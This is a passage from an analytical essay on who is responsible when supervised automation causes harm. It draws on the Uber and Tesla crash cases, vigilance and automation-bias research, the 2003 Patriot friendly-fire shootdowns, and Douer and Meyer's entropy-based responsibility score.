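Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The case went to Sheila Polk, the attorney for a neighbouring county, because the local prosecutors had previously worked with the company. In a letter of 4 March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She gave no reasons, so we can't tell whether she thought Uber had done nothing wrong or thought its failings were not criminal. She returned Vasquez's case to the local prosecutors and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen", which is close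 to the knowledge condition.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019), so no civil jury had to decide how to divide the fault between Uber and Vasquez.

### Convicting the driver

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. The county attorney, Allister Adel, told ABC15 and other media that anyone who gets behind the wheel has a responsibility to operate the vehicle safely. Adel described Vasquez's duty as that of an ordinary driver, even though Vasquez had not been driving in the usual sense.

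In July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that the prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Vasquez's lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, argued that Uber should share the blame for leaving her alone in the car, and asked for six months of unsupervised probation.

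The lawyers also disputed what she had been looking at. They said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she read a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone on her knee. Vasquez had earlier told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, but its data showed no such activity. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to choose between these accounts. Her eyes were off the road in all of them, but how much she is to blame depends on which is true. Someone who watches a television show on duty, against a rule that colleagues have been fired for breaking, has knowingly done wrong, which would satisfy even Zimmerman's strict standard. If she was reading work messages, Uber would have more to explain.

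The second conviction came from a crash in Gardena, near Los Angeles, on 29 December 2019. Kevin Aziz Riad was at the wheel of a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, a system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. The car left a freeway at 74 mph, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. According to Krisher and Dazio (2022), Riad appeared to be the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash involving a partially automated driving system. The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision* reports that a Tesla engineer testified there was no braking.

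Aziz Riad first pleaded not guilty to two counts of vehicular manslaughter. In 2023 he changed his plea to no contest, which meant he accepted a conviction without admitting guilt. He had faced more than seven years in prison, but the judge gave him two years of probation, with conditions including 90 days of house arrest and 100 hours of community service. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla driver sentenced to probation for deadly Autopilot crash* reports that he could go to prison for four years if he broke the terms. He also had to pay $23,000 in restitution.

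When Fortune (2023) reported the restitution that December, Tesla was recalling more than two million cars to fix a defective system that was supposed to make sure drivers paid attention while using Autopilot. The recall followed a two-year federal investigation. It does not show that a better system would have stopped Aziz Riad's car, but a jury dividing the fault would have wanted to know whether one could have. Both his case and Vasquez's ended in pleas, so neither settled that question or tested how far a jury would accept a driver's defence of having relied on the machine.

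### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A civil jury considered the responsibility of both the driver and the manufacturer in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was severely injured. McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides's family, who then sued Tesla.

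In a June 2025 order, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) listed four claims against Tesla: defective design, failure to warn, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the last two before trial. A manufacturing defect makes one car worse than its design, but the plaintiffs objected to the design of Autopilot itself. According to the law firm WSHB, the misrepresentation claim failed because Tesla did not owe the plaintiffs the direct duty that such a claim requires. If Tesla's publicity misled anyone, it was McGee, so the victims couldn't sue as though they had relied on it themselves.

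The remaining claims allowed the jury to consider how Tesla had presented Autopilot. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes two main theories of defective design. One was that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it had not designed the system for. The other was that the car did too little to make sure the driver was paying attention. The plaintiffs also argued that the name "Autopilot" gave drivers an exaggerated idea of what the system could do.

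Each theory describes a different way the manufacturer could have prevented the crash. If the system had been limited to certain roads, McGee would have been driving for himself in Key Largo. With better driver monitoring, he might have looked up, or learned earlier not to look away. If the system had a more modest name, he might have been less willing to reach for the phone. All of these theories assume that McGee was careless, so proof of his carelessness does not refute them.

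Tesla argued that its manual and the car's screen warned drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to override Autopilot at any time, according to the legal study site Quimbee. Judge Bloom thought the manual's warnings seemed unambiguous. But Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Autopilot Suit Over Fatal Florida Crash Goes to Trial* (2025) notes that part of the plaintiffs' complaint was that drivers couldn't easily find them.

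Tesla mainly argued that McGee alone caused the crash. After the verdict, the company said that he had been speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. Blaming the driver had worked before. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* mentions an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the jury cleared Tesla. The plaintiff there was a driver who had been drinking. In *Benavides*, the people seeking compensation had only been standing by the road, and a jury that would award nothing to a careless driver can still compensate bystanders.

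In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was $42.6 million. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* divides that share into $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than cover a loss. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million. The company had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

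Tesla asked the judge to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. Its lawyers argued that the verdict was contrary to Florida law, due process and common sense, and that references to chief executive Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury (Electrek, 2026). Judge Bloom refused in February 2026. According to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026), she wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

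### The appeal

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the case was still pending in November 2026. That month, Tesla again urged the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car, according to Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026). The plaintiffs had replied in September that the jury heard enough evidence to find both that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had misled McGee about its safety, as Curley reported in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026).

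Tesla's argument is strong only if the crash had a single cause. McGee would not have hit the SUV if he had been watching the road, but he might also have avoided it with better monitoring or a limit on where Autopilot worked. The appeal court might still decide that there was too little evidence that these measures would have prevented the crash.

In July 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and its allies raised a more general objection, which doesn't depend on how McGee behaved. They urged the court not to create a duty for carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. If the court accepts this argument, a manufacturer could defend a weak attention monitor by pointing out that its competitors' monitors were no better. Carmakers would have a clearer rule to follow, but the industry's own practices would become the test of whether its cars are safe enough. An association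 of plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that liability encourages companies to make safer products, according to Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026).

The Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026), citing Electrek, reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. A limit of three times Tesla's share of the compensation would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

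The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) goes further and argues that there is no basis for any punishment, partly because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This doesn't follow, because hiding a known danger is no less reprehensible when a driver contributes more to the accident than the danger does. The foundation's better argument is that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible at all. That depends on what Tesla knew and did, including whether it deleted data from the crash, as was suggested at trial.

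### A driver who overrode the car

The question changes when the driver intervenes and makes matters worse, as a crash in Texas shows. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 reached the end of a residential street in Katy, at a junction where drivers had to turn right. It went straight on and crashed into a house at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. A 76-year-old woman inside died.

The driver told police that he had passed out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. The system was actually Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report released in July, found from the car's data that he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

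If this account is correct, the driver overrode the car's speed control, and the speed made the crash far more dangerous. Vasquez, by contrast, failed to override the system. Fortune (2026) took the finding to suggest that the software was not to blame, which is reasonable as a first impression, though the NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause.

The position of the pedal also doesn't show why he pressed it. If he had passed out and his foot had slumped onto the accelerator, he would have caused the crash without acting voluntarily, like the man in Aristotle's example who is carried off by the wind. He might still have to explain why he was driving if, for instance, he knew he was likely to faint. The Next Web reports that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". These suggest he wanted the car to drive more boldly, but they're weak evidence of what he was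 doing when he hit the house.

An accelerator override does not automatically clear the manufacturer either. The jury in *Benavides* gave Tesla a third of the fault even though the company said McGee had also been pressing the pedal. However, the theories that succeeded there would be harder to apply to a driver who deliberately accelerated towards a house, because an alert about inattention would probably not have changed his mind. The victim's family would need a different theory, perhaps that the car should have blocked full acceleration with a house directly ahead.

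### Guilt, shares of fault and blame

These outcomes do not measure moral responsibility. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that a particular defendant committed a particular offence, so Polk's decision not to prosecute Uber is compatible with the NTSB's criticism of the company. The NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil actions for damages.

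The percentages in *Benavides* are easier to misread because they divide a fixed loss. If the jury had also assigned the road authority 20% of the fault for misplacing the stop sign, McGee's share might have fallen to 54%, even though he would have been just as careless.

A manufacturer can also owe compensation without much moral fault. The design claim against Tesla was a strict liability claim, which does not depend on carelessness. The punitive damages imply a harsher judgement, which is one reason the appeal focuses on them.

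The five premises of the clear case are about the supervisor, not the manufacturer's design of the machine. McGee had a duty to watch the road, and he could have stopped the car if he had been looking. This was enough to make him responsible, but the jury still had to examine Autopilot separately.

Tesla's conduct could affect how much we blame McGee. If the company led him to believe that the car would stop by itself, he took a risk that he didn't fully understand. He would still be at fault for ignoring a clear warning on the screen, like John, who started the treadmill after throwing away its booklet unread. But McGee would have a better excuse if Tesla had put the warning somewhere he was unlikely to look, and the company would have to explain why it had put it there.

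## Can a supervisor notice and act in time?

The drone operator who let the ambulance burn was easy to judge because the operator had recognised it with 45 seconds left. Real supervisors must first notice that something is wrong, often after many uneventful hours, and then work out what it is and what to do. Psychologists have studied this kind of watching since the Second World War and found that people do it badly. Even with a working stop button, a supervisor may not recognise a problem in time to decide whether to press it.

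### How the power to override fails

Suppose the drone circles for five hours before it finds a target. The operator studies the picture closely at first, but by the fifth hour is taking little in and hasn't noticed that the drone has drifted from open desert to the edge of a town. The drone locks on to a vehicle, and an alert sounds 25 seconds before impact. The operator spends ten seconds working out where the drone is and another six deciding that the vehicle might be an ambulance. That leaves nine seconds, but an abort takes ten. Steering the drone away by hand might still work, but the operator last did that in training two years ago and turns it the wrong way.

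The abort command worked throughout. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how such failures arise in largely automated factories. Designers automate a process partly because they think people are unreliable, and then leave people the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate, including taking over when something goes wrong.

Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator adjusts a process in a few smooth steps, but one who is out of practice overcorrects and may set it swinging. The operator then can't easily tell whether the original fault or the attempted fix is causing the swings. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because something has probably gone wrong already.

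Understanding the situation also takes time. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to take over suddenly gets no such preparation and must act on very little information.

Bainbridge called checking a computer's decisions an "impossible task" for a person. Engineers install the computer because it makes certain decisions faster and more accurately than a person, and then ask a person to check those decisions. The person can't follow the calculations as they happen, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

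The obvious remedies help only partly. An alarm can draw attention to a fault, but somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators write down readings, but people can copy numbers without thinking about them. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator, although a simulator cannot prepare them for faults that nobody has foreseen. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice at work. Strauch (2017), a retired NTSB investigator, reviewed the paper's influence and concluded that the problems Bainbridge raised remained unresolved three and a half decades later.

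Mica Endsley describes much of what the supervisor loses as "situation awareness", which consists of perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. The drone operator had lost all three by the fifth hour. In *From Here to Autonomy*, Endsley (2017) describes an automation conundrum in which the people overseeing a system become less aware of the situation and less able to take over as the system becomes more automated and reliable. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), a summary of the same work, lists complacency, excessive trust and boredom among the causes, all of which get worse as the automation improves.

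Despite the conundrum, better automation can reduce accidents. If a machine fails a hundred times less often and its supervisor catches half as large a share of the failures, people are much safer overall. But a supervisor is least likely to catch the failures of a machine that rarely fails, and it would be odd to blame someone more harshly for missing a fault because it was rare.

### How long people can watch, and how fast they can take over

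Bainbridge's evidence on attention came from the psychologist Norman Mackworth. In his best-known experiment, published in 1948, British servicemen spent two hours watching a pointer that moved around a blank dial one step per second. Twelve times in each half-hour it took a double step, and they had to press a key when they saw one. They missed about one double step in six in the first half-hour, about one in four in the second, and slightly more after that.

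Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That is strongly worded, since Mackworth's servicemen still caught nearly three-quarters of the double steps after two hours. But one missed warning in four is too many when the supervisor is the last safeguard against a fatal crash. Whether the task is impossible depends on how many misses the organisation can accept.

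In *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined the results of 129 studies of how quickly drivers take back control after a warning. Drivers took a little under three seconds on average, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from less than a second to almost 20. Drivers were slower with a phone or tablet in their hands, and faster when the situation was urgent or they had already taken over once in the same experiment.

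At 60 mph, a car travels about 240 feet in 2.7 seconds. The delay may be longer on the road, because people in a driving simulator usually expect something to happen, and drivers can grab the wheel before they understand why they need to. In the Uber crash, the car's alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for even the quickest of these drivers to respond.

Fresh and attentive people can spot a change much faster. In *Embodied Supervision* (Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie, 2024), ten people watched three moving targets for 90 seconds at a time and identified the one that another person was following with a cursor. They took about 0.6 seconds to spot a switch by eye, and about 0.5 seconds with a hand resting on a joystick that copied the other person's movements. With so few participants, we can't be sure how much the joystick helped. Even in these ideal conditions, they had the wrong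 target selected more than a tenth of the time.

A laboratory test can't show how people supervise their own cars over months. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026) argue that drivers who supervise while their cars steer and brake are legally and morally responsible for machines they have neither the training nor the information to control. They draw on a study by Nordhoff and colleagues, who interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems. Some had knowingly got around the check that their hands were on the wheel. Others were inexperienced or did not understand the system's limits, and so used it where it was unsafe.

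Mukherjee and her co-authors attribute this overreliance to how companies design and sell the cars rather than to reckless drivers. That seems right for drivers who misunderstood the system. It is less convincing for those who deliberately defeated a safety check, because they had at least been told that someone was supposed to pay attention.

The same paper cites interviews by Chu and colleagues with 26 professional safety drivers, who compensated for their cars' weaknesses by braking early, taking over before a difficult manoeuvre and sharing tips with colleagues. So some people do supervise these cars well, although they seem to do it by taking back the driving at difficult moments. Their skill can also hide faults from the manufacturer by preventing the incidents that would reveal them.

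### Believing the machine

An alert supervisor can still miss an error because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without looking for evidence against it.

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, tested this with an interface for supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight and deciding how to use them. According to Sharkey, she compared people's decisions under different degrees of automation. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, people who only had to approve it were significantly less accurate. This finding is his main evidence against level 3 on his scale, because the person may just approve the computer's mistakes.

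In another experiment, reported in *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, people with an automated aid responded correctly to 88.67% of events, against 83.68% for people without one. The aid was right about 88% of the time. People who used it were almost exactly as accurate as the aid, which suggests that on balance they corrected few of its mistakes. An employer might accept that result for routine work, but it is a poor result for a supervisor whose job is to catch the aid's mistakes.

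Training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that interface design can contribute to automation bias even in users as highly trained as pilots.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Sharkey blames these mistakes on operators having too little time to veto an attack, though he dates them to 2004.

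The Patriot's operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode, and can abort the missile in flight in either. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who began working on the system in the late 1970s, explains that its engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot worked lower down, in busier skies, where it was much easier to misidentify an aircraft. The Army originally told crews not to use automatic mode, but changed its mind after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles that left too little time for manual control.

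In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic identification request and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists many contributing causes. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave its crew no warning. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of identification signal. The battery's computer used a very broad description of anti-radiation missiles, based on models from around the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have. The battery's communications equipment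 was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had only a radio relay to headquarters and a poor picture of nearby aircraft. The Army had trained the Patriot crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

It isn't entirely clear whether this crew was in the loop or on it. The Ministry describes the battery as "autonomous", but means that it was cut off from headquarters. It also says that the crew decided whether to engage, which suggests that they had to authorise the launch. But Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The crew therefore either approved a mistaken attack or failed to veto one. Their best defence either way is that they had a minute to act, and almost everything they could see indicated that a missile was about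 to kill them.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system couldn't fire, even in automatic mode, until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, according to Hawley, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to intercept, its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

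US Central Command described the launch differently. It found that two Patriot batteries and the command centre all mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Each post's report made the others more confident, and the centre then ordered two missiles to be launched. In this version, the officer meant to fire but was wrong about the target, whereas in Hawley's the officer didn't realise that the order would fire anything. The knowledge condition is in doubt in both, but an investigator would ask why three posts made the same mistake in the first case, and why a command that sounded like preparation launched missiles in the second.

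Nobody was punished for either shootdown. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that investigators found no negligence by the crew that destroyed the Tornado. After the F/A-18 was lost, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at the command post for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thinks the board judged with hindsight and the reprimand was unwarranted. Central Command decided against any disciplinary action. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the "young men" responsible.

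### What the Army already knew

In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army about the risks of automation in air defence. Twelve years later, a member of the team investigating the shootdowns told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) adds that a series of tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training never covered this. He warns against blaming the operators too much, because they did what the Army had taught them to do.

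In a briefing quoted in GovExec's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that Patriot officers' training had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied".

Trusting the system was especially risky because the sky was full of friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign and nine engagements of enemy missiles. US Patriot units made 11 engagements in total, so 18% were against their own side. The two shootdowns were rare only relative to the number of flights, at roughly one for every 20,000. A crew that knew these numbers would have had good reason to doubt the symbol on the screen for at least a few more seconds.

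The Board recommended giving operators more control. The Army added checks and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened their training and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests.

The crew of the warship USS *Gettysburg* made a similar mistake in December 2024, when they took an F/A-18 returning from an attack in Yemen for an incoming missile and shot it down. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that key systems had been failing for weeks. As with the Patriot, asking only what the crew did in the last few minutes would miss some of the people who could have prevented the shootdown.

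### Is a few seconds' veto worth having?

Sharkey argues against short veto periods by distinguishing quick, automatic thinking from slow deliberation. Quick thinking works well for riding a bicycle or playing tennis, but people who rely on it ignore ambiguity, look for evidence that confirms what they already believe and don't consider what information might be missing. Under time pressure, people have to rely mostly on quick thinking. If the computer identifies a truck's cargo as rifles, they may mistake rakes for rifles.

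He also objects that giving a supervisor only a veto means treating unexamined targets as legitimate, whereas the law of war requires people to presume that someone is a civilian if there is doubt.

The usual reply is that some attacks leave no time for closer supervision. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites a report that the Tor-M1, a Russian-made air-defence system, can take as little as eight seconds from identifying a target to launching a missile. Hawley, a critic of the Patriot, accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm a crew trying to approve every shot. A supervisor who distrusts the machine and keeps interfering could also get people killed.

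This reply justifies letting the machine act quickly, but it doesn't show that the person watching it has meaningful control. Bode and Watts think such control requires the operator to understand how the system chooses targets, understand the situation and be able to scrutinise the system's decisions. Eight seconds is hardly enough time for that scrutiny, and they conclude that air-defence operators are unintentionally "set up to fail". Bainbridge had reached a similar view about factories, arguing that if a fault becomes dangerous within seconds, the response must be automatic, and that engineers shouldn't build the plant if they can't make that response reliable enough.

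Both sides can be right about different situations. A ship that automatically shoots at missiles over an empty sea is unlikely to hit a civilian, and its crew may die if it waits. A battery beside a busy air route is more likely to hit the wrong aircraft. The Defense Science Board thought the Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, but in 2003 the crews faced nine enemy missiles among tens of thousands of friendly flights. The important decision in that case was whether to use automatic mode at all, and commanders had far longer than a minute to make it.

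*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, likewise argues that weaknesses such as opacity and unreliability in unfamiliar situations are "upstream design problems, not operator problems". By the time a weapon is in service, its designers have largely fixed what its software lets the operator see and do. But a commander can still decide where to use the weapon, and the operator may still have a chance to stop it.

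### Unwilling or unable to watch

Two hypothetical operators both miss the drone's change of target in the fifth hour. One has been watching a film, and the other has been trying to concentrate only on the screen since the shift began. Both had a duty to watch and a working abort command, and the ambulance burns in both cases. But the first chose to look away and could easily have looked back, while the second was attempting something few people, if any, can do reliably.

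It would be a bad excuse for the first operator to say that the film made no difference because nobody can concentrate for five hours. An operator who tries to keep watch still catches many of the warnings, as Mackworth's servicemen did, and the film took away that chance. Boredom may explain why the operator put the film on, and a sensible employer would have expected it, but it didn't make the operator unable to keep watch.

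We should be more careful in judging the second operator. The research shows that people will miss some warnings during a long watch, but not that this operator could not have caught this one. A little more effort might have been enough, but nobody can measure that effort afterwards, and other conscientious people would have missed a warning too. It seems fair to excuse the operator unless there is evidence they had stopped trying. Someone who holds operators responsible whenever they could and should have noticed might disagree, but would first have to explain why we can expect one person to do what most people can't.

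The operator may instead be to blame for taking the job. If a contractor knows that one person can't watch a screen safely for 12 hours, but promises to do so to win the work, the contractor is responsible for that promise and for the harm it was likely to cause. Like Aristotle's drunk offenders, the contractor could have avoided becoming unable to pay attention. This reasoning doesn't apply to most supervisors, who have never read a study of vigilance and honestly believe that they can pay attention. A soldier under orders may also have no real opportunity to refuse, but one who notices that they can no longer concentrate should still say so and ask someone to take over.

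The people who assign the task usually know more and have more choices than the operator. They can shorten the watch, add a second person, install a better alarm or switch the machine to a slower mode. After the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane asked Army researchers how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". By then the Army had put crews in that position for years, and Hawley had warned it in 1992.

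Assigning someone a hard monitoring task isn't always wrong, since a hospital or an army might have nobody else to send, and an imperfect watcher can be much better than none. But whoever assigns the task has to plan for the warnings the watcher will miss. A commander who needs a screen watched all night could change the watcher every half-hour. If the commander instead leaves one soldier there until morning to save on staff, and the soldier fails to notice an ambulance, the commander should be the first to explain why it was missed.

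## How much does a supervisor contribute, and is blame proportionate?

A soldier supervising an autonomous weapon may never change anything it does. If the weapon attacks an ambulance, it can seem unfair to put most of the blame on someone who played so small a part. To judge whether it is unfair, we need to know how much supervisors contribute, which engineers have tried to measure, and how much people blame them, which psychologists have studied in experiments.

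### A score for the supervisor's contribution

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) introduces a score for how much of a joint decision comes only from the person. It runs from 0, when the machine fully determines the decision, to 1, when the machine has no influence. Douer and Meyer call it a measure of causal responsibility, but it averages a person's contribution over many decisions, and we usually want to know what someone contributed to one outcome.

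The score uses entropy, which measures how uncertain we are about something before we find out. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, because we have no idea how it will land. A coin that lands heads nine times out of ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because we could guess heads and usually be right. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. If p is the probability of each possible outcome, the formula is:

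H = −Σ p log₂ p

Let Y be the machine's classification of an object, as a target or not, and let Z be the final action, to attack it or not. H(Z) is our uncertainty about the action when we know nothing else. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once we know the machine's classification. The score is the fraction that remains:

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Suppose a weapon recommends attacking half of the objects it detects. Its operator vetoes one in ten of these recommendations and never attacks anything else. The weapon therefore attacks 45% of all objects, which makes H(Z) about 0.993 bits. When the weapon doesn't recommend an attack, there is none, so no uncertainty remains. When it does, there is a one-in-ten chance of a veto, which has an entropy of 0.469 bits. The weapon recommends an attack half the time, so H(Z|Y) is half of 0.469, or about 0.234. Dividing this by 0.993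 gives a score of about 0.24.

| Recommended attacks the operator vetoes | H(Z\|Y) | H(Z) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.500 | 0.811 | 0.62 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.234 | 0.993 | 0.24 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.040 | 1.000 | 0.04 |
| None | 0 | 1.000 | 0 |

The score doesn't depend on whether the vetoes are good. An operator who vetoed a random tenth of the attacks would score 0.24, and so would one who vetoed exactly the tenth that would have hit civilians. An operator who always did the opposite of what the machine recommended would score 0, because we could predict every action from the machine's classification. The score measures how far people depart from the machine in ways we can't predict from its output, which is only part of what we mean by a contribution.

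### When the machine is better than the person

To predict the score for a particular system, Douer and Meyer used signal detection theory, a standard way to describe how well people or instruments tell real signals from things that resemble them. In their example, the machine and the operator each observe a different property of an object, such as its radar signature and its appearance. Each property tends to be higher for targets than for other objects, but the ranges overlap, so both observers make mistakes. An observer's sensitivity is the difference between the average for targets and the average for other objects, in standard deviations. With a threshold that favors neither answer, an observer with a sensitivity of 1 is right about 69% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 2.3 about 87%.

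The operator combines both sources of information and makes the final decision. The better the machine is, the more often a sensible operator will follow it, and the lower the operator's responsibility score. If the operator and the machine's designers have the same priorities, the score drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to zero once it is more than three times as sensitive. When the machine is less than a third as sensitive as the operator, the operator is almost entirely responsible in the model's sense.

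If the operator and the machine are equally sensitive, the score is between 40% and 60% when both are good and between 60% and 80% when both are poor, since a poor machine gives the operator little reason to change their mind.

The score can rise when the designers and the operator have different priorities. If the designers worried most about missing a target and the operator worries most about hitting civilians, the machine will recommend attacks on much weaker evidence than the operator would accept. It can then be rational for the operator to overrule the machine, even if it is more sensitive than the operator. In one of the model's cases, where the machine was three times as sensitive, the score was below 10% when their thresholds were similar and between 40% and 50% when the thresholds differed by more than a factor of ten.

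The model gives the same score to an operator in the loop and an operator on the loop if we ignore time. In both cases the operator considers every object and decides whether to attack it, and the only difference is whether they have to press a button to start the attack or to stop it. But Baum and Laux distinguished these positions by what happens if the person does nothing, and the operator in the model never fails to act by accident. If operators can fall asleep or run out of time, the two positions are no longer equivalent.

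The model also assumes that the operator is perfectly rational, knows how reliable the machine is, and makes observation errors that are unrelated to the machine's. It assumes that both perform at a steady level, so the operator doesn't learn or get tired. This last assumption would not hold for Mackworth's servicemen, who began to miss more signals within an hour of starting their watch. Douer and Meyer acknowledge these limits and treat their figures as a best case.

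Even so, they conclude that simple demands to keep a human in the loop "can be misleading and futile". An operator who sits in a closed room and presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, because the weapon can't fire without the button. But the operator scores 0 because the light is their only information.

### What people do with a better machine

Real people don't always follow a machine when they should. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the model on 60 students, who played factory quality inspectors. The students saw rectangles of different heights and had to reject the defective ones, which were taller on average. A red or green square showed how an automatic system had classified each item. Students gained one point for a correct answer, lost one point for rejecting a good item, and lost two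 points for accepting a defective one.

Half of the students had an easy version of the task and half had a hard one, in which the heights overlapped more. Every student worked with both an accurate system and a less accurate one, for 100 items each, the first 50 of which were practice. The researchers then compared the scores the model predicted with the students' actual scores.

| Student's sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Predicted score | Measured score |
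|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

The model did well except when students with the hard task used the accurate system. These students contributed nearly four times as much as they should have, which made their decisions worse. The students and the system together had a sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone, so the students would have done better to follow it on every item. Douer and Meyer attribute this to the students overestimating their own ability.

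A second experiment gave the hard task to another 30 students. Their score with the accurate system was 43%, again far above the predicted 12%. They also used an equally sensitive system with a much lower threshold, which caught almost every defective item but also flagged about 65% of the good ones. For this system, the model predicted 73% and the students scored 85%. They were right to rely on it less, since only about half of its red signals were correct.

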